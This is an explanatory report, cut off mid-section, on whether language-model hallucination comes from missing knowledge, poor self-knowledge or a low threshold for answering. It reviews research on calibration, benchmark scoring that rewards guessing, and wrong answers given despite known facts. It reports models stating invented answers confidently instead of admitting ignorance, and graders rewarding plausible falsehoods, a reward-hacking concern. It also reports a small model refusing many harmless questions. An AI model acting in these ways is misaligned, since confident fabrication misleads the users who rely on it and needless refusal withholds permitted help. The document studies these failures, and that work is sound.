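# Is Making Things Up a Character Flaw or a Competence Failure in Language Models?

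## The question and the three things that can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer most everyday factual questions correctly, but occasionally they give an invented name, date or court case in the same assured tone. Researchers call these answers hallucinations and disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model lacks the fact, and another is that training has left it with a habit of answering when it should say that it does not know.

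One example shows how hard it is to tell a character flaw from a competence failure. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB actually stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software for mapping the differences among many genomes at once (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024, *Building pangenome graphs*). ChatGPT did hedge a little, noting that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it invented the meaning it called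 one of the most common.

None of the three models replied "I don't know" or asked for context, and we can't tell why from their answers alone. They may never have learned the right expansion. They may have learned it but would have given it only if the question had been phrased differently. Or an internal signal might have marked the guess as poor, and the model gave it anyway.

### From text predictor to assistant

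Developers train a chatbot in two rounds. In the first, they have a model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjust it whenever it predicts badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the resulting base model has seen only examples of fluent text, with no labels marking which statements are true. The model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. The writing it imitates also contains few admissions of ignorance. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a legal brief. No lawyer writes in a brief that they don't know the case law, so when a text predictor has no real precedent to cite, an invented citation is closer to the expected text than an admission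 of ignorance. In the second round, called post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on sample conversations and then rewarding the kinds of reply they prefer. The model can learn to say "I don't know" at this stage, but it can also learn that guessing is rewarded, since most of the tests developers care about give a blank answer no more credit than a wrong one.

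### Hallucination, abstention, calibration, confabulation

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that an error with an honest hedge is "a hypothesis offered for consideration" rather than a hallucination. Most researchers seem to agree, but don't apply this distinction in their own work. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

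Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". It differs from refusing on policy grounds, as a model does when it takes a request to be harmful. *Know2Guess*, a 2026 benchmark of how models behave at the edge of their knowledge, found that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 67% of the questions on policy grounds, including harmless ones. A test has to count the two separately, because treating those refusals as admissions of ignorance would rate the model far too highly.

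Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and gets 60% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to decline. For that, confidence has to be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones. Below, "self-knowledge" means this ability to tell the questions one would get right from those one would get wrong.

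"Confabulation" causes more trouble, because three groups use it to mean three different things. Clinicians use it for patients who fill a gap in memory without intending to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he falsely replied that they were adopted. Such patients also have "a great feeling of rightness", according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, a clinical trial. So the clinical condition includes a failure of self-knowledge as well as missing memory.

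In machine learning, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib answers correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, given identical instructions. The definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

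Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite way. For them it is an error that persists however the question is reworded or the instructions or sampling settings are changed. If some variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", after the old puzzle in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark even though they know it was Noah. By their definition, the sotorasib answer would be a semantic illusion, since the model sometimes gets it right. All these uses of "confabulation" involve making up a specific answer without adequate grounds, and this report uses the word in that sense except where a study defines it differently.

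Kim and colleagues tested two mid-sized open models with instructions to give only an answer, and classified 36% of the wrong answers as confabulations, meaning that the knowledge seemed to be absent or out of reach. When they added an instruction variant that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share fell to 4%, and nearly all of the difference was reclassified as expressed uncertainty. Most of these errors therefore involved both a gap in knowledge and a readiness to answer anyway, and one added line changed that readiness. The figures don't show whether the models, given the same invitation, also declined questions they could have answered, because the labelling rule gives priority to a correct answer under any variant.

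### Two views, and why two are too few

The competence view holds that models make things up because they lack some ability. *Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 reply to OpenAI, defends an extreme version of this view, arguing that nothing inside a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, corresponds to ignorance. On this account, a rare fact and a missing one both register as weak statistical signals, and a model that says "I don't know" is reproducing a phrase that similar contexts have triggered before. If that is right, rewarding models for modesty cannot make them recognize when they don't know something.

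The disposition view holds that models make things up because training has shaped them to answer. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, and "character flaw" is the everyday name for a bad one. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended product of training objectives and test scoring, and reject the idea that it is an inherent defect. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a blog post, makes the case by comparison with school exams. Its author used to guess on multiple-choice questions but never on short-answer ones, and he thinks shame is what stops most people from inventing a whole essay. Models, he writes, have no shame. Training a base model rewards right guesses and does not punish wrong ones, the argument runs, so the model always guesses, and post-training brings the habit down to a level the company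 can accept. (Whether such a guess amounts to a lie is a separate matter.)

Treating hallucination as either a character flaw or a competence failure leaves something out. A page on the If Anyone Builds It website calls hallucinations both a limitation and a misalignment, and says that AI systems "either can't always notice or don't always care". There are therefore three distinct possible faults: a model may not have the fact, may not notice that it is making one up, or may not care.

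The most familiar problem is missing knowledge, where the model lacks the needed fact or no wording of the question will draw it out. In the PGGB case, the model would be unable to retrieve the name "PanGenome Graph Builder".

A model with poor self-knowledge cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Its internal confidence in "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would be as high as its confidence in "Paris" as the capital of France.

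The remaining fault is an answering threshold set too low. The threshold is how confident a model must be in an answer to give it instead of abstaining. With this fault, the model would correctly have low confidence in "Perfect Guard Group Buy" but would give that answer anyway.

Missing knowledge and poor self-knowledge are failures of competence. Making the model more willing to decline gives it neither the missing fact nor better judgement of what it knows. A low threshold for answering is a policy, and the only one of the three that is plainly a disposition, because a developer could in principle raise it without teaching the model anything about the world. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a 2026 study of whether open models follow a stated scoring rule, splits the task in a similar way. It argues that a model can follow such a rule only if abstaining is an available reply, the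 model applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

A knowledge gap alone cannot cause a hallucination, because a model that recognised the gap and had a sensible threshold for answering would say "I don't know". Knowing less can even make declining easier. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, but one that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Whether a threshold is too low depends on the stakes. If a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and minus L points for an error, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This beats a blank only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so the sensible threshold is 50% when an error loses one point and 75% when it loses three. A user who asks for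 a best guess in effect sets the threshold at zero. Even a faultless model that answers whenever it is at least 75% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, can be wrong in up to a quarter of its answers.

### One hundred questions

Three hypothetical versions of a model have the same knowledge, and each would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. They differ only in which questions they decline to answer.

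Model A answers every question. Model B declines 38 questions, including 32 of the 40 it would get wrong and 6 of the 60 it would get right. Model C also declines 38, but picks them at random. Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the net score subtracts one point per error.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | about 37 |
| Wrong | 40 | 8 | about 25 |
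| Declined | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% | 37% |
| Net score | 20 | 46 | 12 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 60% | 87% | 60% |
| Non-abstention rate | 100% | 17% | 40% |

A has the highest accuracy, although it makes five times as many errors as B. When each error loses a point, B is far ahead. C declines as often as B but finishes behind A on both scores. Its answers are no more trustworthy than A's, since 60% are right in either case. Heavier penalties don't make C's declining worthwhile, because it has the same effect as A declining 38% of questions at random. That multiplies A's net score by 0.62, whatever the penalty. It helps only when A's score is below zero, and then declining every question would do better still.

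Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can measure the difference between B and C. It separates sensitivity, how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, where the observer draws the line. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 paper, applies the method to when language models should act. It gives the standard formula for sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of answerable questions that a model answers, F is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, and z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For B, H is 0.90 and F is 0.20, so sensitivity is about 2.1. For C, both are 0.62, so sensitivity is zero. Their criteria are close, at −0.22 and −0.31. The formula gives no usable value for A, because H and F are both 1 and z(1) is infinite. This is appropriate, because a model that never declines would give the same answers whether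 it had excellent self-knowledge or none.

Model B's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than is typical of real systems. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a right answer picked at random carries more confidence than a wrong one picked at random; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, B's AUROC is 0.93. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Suppose B had an AUROC of 0.79, the average that Farquhar and colleagues obtained with their detection method across 30 pairings of model and task. To decline the same 32 questions it would have answered wrongly, B would also have to decline about 23 it would have answered correctly, instead of 6. Its accuracy would drop to 37%, though its net score of 29 would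 still be higher than A's 20. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found the same dependence on self-knowledge in real models, reporting a rank correlation of 0.80 between a measure of self-knowledge and the accuracy that a model gains by answering only the half of the questions on which it is most confident.

A and B have rough counterparts among released models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the remaining 63.2%. So o4-mini was more accurate but made more than three times as many errors. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini all but stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly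 above o4-mini's 20.2%. The two models therefore hold about the same amount of knowledge, and their first results differed mostly because GPT-5-mini had a higher threshold for answering. The extra answers are also evidence about GPT-5-mini's self-knowledge. It attempted roughly 62 more questions in every hundred and gained about 6 right answers, so if its earlier answers stayed much the same, about nine in ten of its earlier abstentions were on questions it would have got wrong.

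The bottom row of the table needs explaining, because leaderboards often print it under another name. The non-abstention rate is, of the questions a model does not get right, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, call it the "hallucination rate". They divide the incorrect answers by the sum of the incorrect, partially correct and declined ones. That sum, as a share of all questions, is one minus accuracy, which gives an exact identity:

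wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × non-abstention rate

where wrong answers are a share of all questions. For Model B it reads 0.46 × 0.174 = 0.08. On the original benchmark GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but with a rate of 26% it was wrong on about 22%. It knew much less and misled less than half as often. Rates have since come down a long way at the top. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the harder version of October 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, which caps its wrong answers at 4% of all questions whatever its accuracy.

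Anyone comparing published hallucination rates should check how each is defined. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the rate as wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 40% for Model A and 8% for Model B. Under the leaderboard's definition, the rates are 100% and 17%.

The identity does not split into competence times character, with accuracy measuring what a model knows and the non-abstention rate measuring how it behaves. In the table, B and C decline equally often, yet their rates are 17% and 40%, and that gap comes entirely from self-knowledge. Accuracy also depends on more than what a model knows, since all three models have the same 60 answers within reach but score 60%, 54% and 37%.

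### What each fault predicts

If missing knowledge causes most hallucinations, they should be most common for facts that appear rarely in the training data. Rewording the question or sampling again should seldom recover the right answer, and researchers who look inside the model should find no trace of that answer. The main remedy should be to teach the model more facts or give it a search engine. Models of similar accuracy should also give similar numbers of wrong answers, but o4-mini and GPT-5-mini give very different numbers despite their similar accuracy.

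If a model has poor self-knowledge, its stated confidence and any confidence signal in its internal activity should look much the same before a right answer as before a wrong one. Rewarding such a model for abstaining would push it towards Model C, so it would decline more often but withhold right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones.

If the threshold is to blame, the model's internal signals should separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, even though it gives both. A one-line instruction or a stated penalty for errors should change how often it declines to answer, without adding any new facts, and it should decline mainly when it would have been wrong. Further training should be able to greatly change how often the model answers without much change in what it can answer when told to guess.

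A finding will be hard to classify when a probe (a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity) detects that an answer is about to be wrong, but the model gives it anyway. The model's policy may be to answer despite a usable warning, or the model may be unable to use the warning because it never reaches the part of the model that chooses the words. To tell these apart, researchers have to strengthen the signal or raise the stated penalty for an error, then see whether the model begins to decline the questions it would have answered wrongly.

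## What theory says about unavoidable errors and rewarded guesses

The most discussed theory of hallucination lends support to both views. Kalai and colleagues released it as an OpenAI preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They prove that a base model, trained only to predict text, must get some kinds of fact wrong, which sounds like a competence failure. They also argue that popular tests reward guessing, which would give a finished assistant a disposition to guess. However, the proof doesn't cover finished assistants, and the argument about tests isn't evidence of how any company trained its models.

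### Judging and writing

The proof links two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every possible text and a high probability can count as a judgment of "valid". Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model that judges badly must also make errors when it writes.

Take all the plausible statements on some topic and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E, writing |V| and |E| for the number in each group. For one person's birthday, |V| is 1 and |E| is 364. The researchers assume that the training text contains no errors at all, so bad data can't be the explanation. They then set the model an exam. Half of it consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random. The model marks a statement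 valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the share of the exam that the model gets wrong, then

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it marks valid and the total frequency of those statements in the source.

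The model can fail the exam by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) on the exam. To accept an error, the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates that error with at least twice the error's exam weight. For the other kind of failure, suppose the valid statements that the model rejects make up 30% of the source, and therefore 15% of the exam. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output must also be statements that it rejects. Few of these can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each rejected one gets a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore errors, which is again about twice the 15% share on the exam. The term |V|/|E| accounts for the small part that is valid.

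The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a woman's date of birth is missing from a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date invalid, which makes δ zero. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the exam, so m is 1/2. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

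Without the correction for miscalibration, the theorem would be absurd, since some models never err. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through several examples in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Kalai. A model that always writes "I don't know" has an error rate of zero, but it gives all its probability to one sentence that is rare in the source, so δ is close to 1 and the bound does not require any errors. A model that only repeats its training data also makes no errors. If the data contain every valid statement, δ is also zero. If some are missing, δ equals the share of the source that the model has missed, and the bound again falls to zero or below.

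Ordinary training pushes δ towards zero because it minimises a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that comes next. If the statements a model marks valid make up 60% of the source but only 50% of its output, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ is zero for a model that has reached a minimum and is flexible enough to make the adjustment. This is a weak kind of calibration, since a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have a δ of zero, despite having learned nothing. The OpenAI preprint also reprints charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

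### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, from the training data alone. They count the questions whose answer appears exactly once in the data and divide by the number of training examples. If this "singleton rate" is 20% for birthdays, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

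The errors fall on birthdays the model has never seen. It may have memorised the once-seen birthdays perfectly, and these singletons serve only to estimate how many unseen birthdays there are. If we remove one example at random from the training data, the rest will contain no other mention of that birthday exactly when it was a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the chance of this happening, and the next question from the same source should be about an unseen birthday about as often. The idea goes back to Alan Turing.

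The model can do no better than chance on a birthday it never saw in training. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the true date as if it were drawn after training. This changes nothing for the model, which never had any information about the date. Whatever rule it uses to accept or reject dates, it will on average misjudge half of the exam.

The full bound for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples, is

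error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term is about half a percentage point. Its numerator is 2 because both "I don't know" and the true date count as valid replies. The third term allows for chance in sampling and shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a million examples it is about 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 1.5 points, and the guarantee rises to about 18%, less any miscalibration. The researchers also construct a calibrated model that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the other questions.

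Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the writers of that text give a certain person's birthday 80% of the time and say they don't know it the other 20%. A model that matches the text will also give a date 80% of the time, whether or not it has ever seen the right one, because it has learned how often writers claim to know.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of once-seen facts. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This matches the trade-off between calibration and hallucination that the theorem predicts. However, the simulations used small statistical models of text, so they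 are better evidence for the mathematics than for how ChatGPT behaves.

None of this shows poor self-knowledge. In the birthday example, a model that doesn't know the date spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which is a clear internal sign of ignorance. It still writes a false date because a base model's task is to produce text like its source, and its source contains dates. Of the three faults, the errors in the theorem combine missing knowledge with a policy of answering that the model has copied from human writing.

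### Capitals, references and letters

Country capitals appear repeatedly in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is practically zero and the bound requires no errors. Models in fact rarely get them wrong.

Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. A paper's title may appear on the writer's web page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' bibliographies. References should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet they have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues respond that the cause could instead be what statisticians call a poor model. The facts appear in the data often enough, but the model can't represent them accurately, just as a straight line can't trace a circle. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a simple database would.

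They have a separate bound for this. If even the best judge obtainable from a given type of model misclassifies a share m of the exam, every model of that type must have an error rate of at least about 2m, minus the same corrections. Their example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which chose each word based only on the two before it. In "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", those two words are "out of" both times, so the model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It must be wrong at least half the time on this pair, however much text it was trained on.

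In a more recent example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

Letter counting is a convincing example because a better method fixed it. For references, the researchers only suggest the poor-model explanation and don't test it. There is some reason to doubt that it is the full explanation. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found that asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models but not in the base models as a group. A weakness in how networks store titles should affect both kinds of model.

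### Why a guess never loses

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to decline. Kalai and colleagues explain that some survive because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse than leaving a blank. OpenAI gives the example of guessing "September 10" as a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, a guesser would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would still rank above a model that declined every time. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

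Deducting L points for each error raises the confidence threshold for answering, t, from zero to L/(1 + L), and the expected loss from answering below it grows quickly.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

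A test can also reward blanks instead of penalizing errors. Giving 1 for a right answer, t for a blank and 0 for an error creates the same incentives as deducting L for an error. The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* version. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for an error on questions with five options. That set the threshold at 20%, so blind guessing earned nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option gained on average by guessing.

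To see how common right-or-wrong scoring is, the researchers examined ten tests from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where models repair real software and an admission of failure scores the same as a faulty repair. The exception was WildBench, where another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

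Ten tests is a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their prominence. They acknowledge that HELM, one of the collections they drew on, contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". Their claim is about the headline numbers, and it seems right about those. Scoring practice has also begun to change since the survey. In 2026, Anthropic reported a net score that subtracts a point for each error.

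Whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on how the test is scored. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change for all four. The researchers propose keeping the existing tests but stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is wanted.

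### Does the bound apply to a finished assistant?

The bound covers any model with a small δ, which is expected when a model is trained to predict text. Post-training optimises a different objective. Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", because they should not hallucinate. Vempala, one of the four researchers, said in a December 2025 talk on the OpenAI paper that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

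"Calibrated" here means that the model's output resembles its source, so this is not advice to make models misjudge their own confidence. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than human writers do is miscalibrated in this sense, but it may still have an excellent estimate of its chance of being right, which a good assistant needs.

Giving up calibration doesn't by itself prevent falsehoods, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to the simpler setting of Kalai and Vempala and consider any model that innovates, meaning that it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. They prove that the chance that such a model, calibrated or not, gives some probability to falsehoods is at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of facts and |U| is the vastly larger number of statements missing from the training data. Adding more data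 doesn't help if the model continues to innovate. A model can avoid the problem completely only by never writing anything that wasn't in the data.

That result would suggest that hallucination is unavoidable, but it depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination while innovation continues. In a toy experiment, they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together, but they counted output as hallucination only if it didn't pass for a review.

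### From scores to training

The argument about tests shows which behaviour scores favour. Whether it explains how actual models behave depends on how developers use the scores, which Kalai and colleagues don't measure. They say, plausibly, that scores guide the choice of data, designs and algorithms throughout development. OpenAI concedes in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Naboulsi points out that the theory includes both inability and incentive as causes without separating them empirically, and that proving the role of reward would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

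*Paper close reading* raises a stronger objection. If developers train models to maximise scores on benchmarks that reward guessing, hallucination should have become worse as scores rose, but at the leading companies it has become much rarer. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for the date of Kalai's birthday, one of the preprint's own test questions, and both declined to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept that rates have fallen substantially and argue only that scoring holds back further progress, a more modest claim that fits the record better. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy evidently doesn't settle every decision.

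The same post raises the question of grader errors. During post-training, human raters or reward models (programs trained to imitate their preferences) may fail to notice a plausible falsehood and reward it. This is a different mechanism from giving no credit for blanks, and a penalty may not fix it. Suppose a grader passes half of all false answers as true. With a penalty of one point, a false answer gains a point half the time and loses one half the time. It averages zero, the same as a blank, so any chance of being right again makes guessing the better choice. With a penalty of three, the confidence above which guessing beats a blank drops from 75% to 50%. Kalai and colleagues mention that automated graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, but their analysis assumes a grader that makes no mistakes.

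### What "not inherent" requires

The preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is an inherent defect. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it had stored, did sums, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

The example proves that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but it relies on a database that can check whether it contains an entry. A language model's task is harder because it has no list of its facts to check. It needs an internal estimate of whether an answer is right, and post-training has to teach it to abstain when that estimate is low. OpenAI argues that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate, which suggests that good estimates are attainable but doesn't show that any particular model makes them. Abstaining also prevents only the errors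 that a model is uncertain about. The preprint lists false statements in the training data among the causes of error, and a model that is 95% sure of a popular myth will repeat it under any threshold in the table above.

*Incentives or Ontology?* argues that a transformer has no usable estimate of whether it is right. It also argues that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it must produce some continuation, but "I don't know" is itself a continuation, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Its evidence is an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those it can't confirm. The checker prevented all false answers in the tests, which shows that an outside check can be sufficient but not that it is necessary. The *Nature* version appeared four months after this rebuttal and does not cite it.

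The dispute depends on whether a model tends to abstain on questions it would otherwise get wrong. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that it does, because a much larger share of its answers was right when it could decline than when it was told to guess. If certain questions merely triggered the phrase "I don't know", whether or not the model could answer them, the two shares should have been about the same.

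## Tests of whether the model had the right answer

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model could have given the right one. To find out, researchers ask the model about the same fact under different conditions. If it answers correctly under some conditions but not others, it can't simply lack the fact. Estimates of the share of errors like this range from under a tenth to more than half, even for similar small models, mainly because researchers disagree about how much proof of knowledge to require.

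### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Earlier studies had shown that a change of prompt can make a model answer wrongly even when it knows the answer. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Technion and Google, introduced a method called WACK ("Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge") to measure how often this happens. The researchers put general-knowledge questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a model as knowing a fact if all six answers were right and as not knowing it if all six were wrong, and they set aside the questions in between.

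The researchers then asked the known questions again with four different lead-ins. One told the model to be entirely factual. Another imitated the voice of a particular kind of person. A third described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test on which half marks were enough and a guess was better than a blank. The last gave three other questions with false answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. The models now got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, questions and lead-in. Even when told to be factual, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the arctic fox.

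The lead-in with false answers produced the highest error rates, but these are the least informative, because a fourth false answer is a reasonable way for a base model to continue after three. With the other lead-ins, which contained no false answers, the models missed 4% to 14% of the known questions. Telling the models that half marks were enough made little difference. On TriviaQA, Llama missed 6.2% of the known questions with the Alice and Bob story and 5.3% when told to be factual. If the errors came from something like carelessness, permission to be careless should have raised the error rate more, but this is only weak evidence because base models follow instructions unreliably.

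A follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), replaced the false answers with prompts resembling ordinary user requests and found error rates of 4% to 11% on known questions. It also reports how many questions were known and unknown, so we can estimate each group's share of the errors. For Llama, 66% of the TriviaQA questions counted as known, and 31% counted as unknown because it failed all six attempts. With the new prompts, it missed 5.2% of the known questions, or about 3.4 of every hundred asked. If it still failed all the unknown ones, only about a tenth of its errors were on known questions. On Natural Questions, where far fewer were known, the share was about a twentieth. By this test, missing knowledge accounts for at least nine in ten of a small model's errors.

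The researchers also checked whether the two kinds of error respond differently to attempts to correct them. In the 2024 study, adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions but only about 1% to 3% of the rest. Some of this difference follows from how they chose the questions. They counted a question as known if the model got it right with another prompt, so almost any change of prompt should bring back some right answers. Simhi and colleagues report that other instructions worked just as well.

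The 2025 check used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. The researchers measured how activity differed between right and wrong answers, then shifted it towards the pattern for right ones. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. Steering adds no facts, so the corrections on unknown questions suggest that a model can fail a question six times in a row and still have the fact.

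### Confident errors on known facts

*HACK* sorts errors by how certain the model was as well as by whether it knew the fact. This gives four categories:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Informed hedging" is a misleading name, because the answer need not contain a hedge. Researchers calculate certainty from the model's output, and a model can state an answer flatly when its calculated certainty is low. Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.

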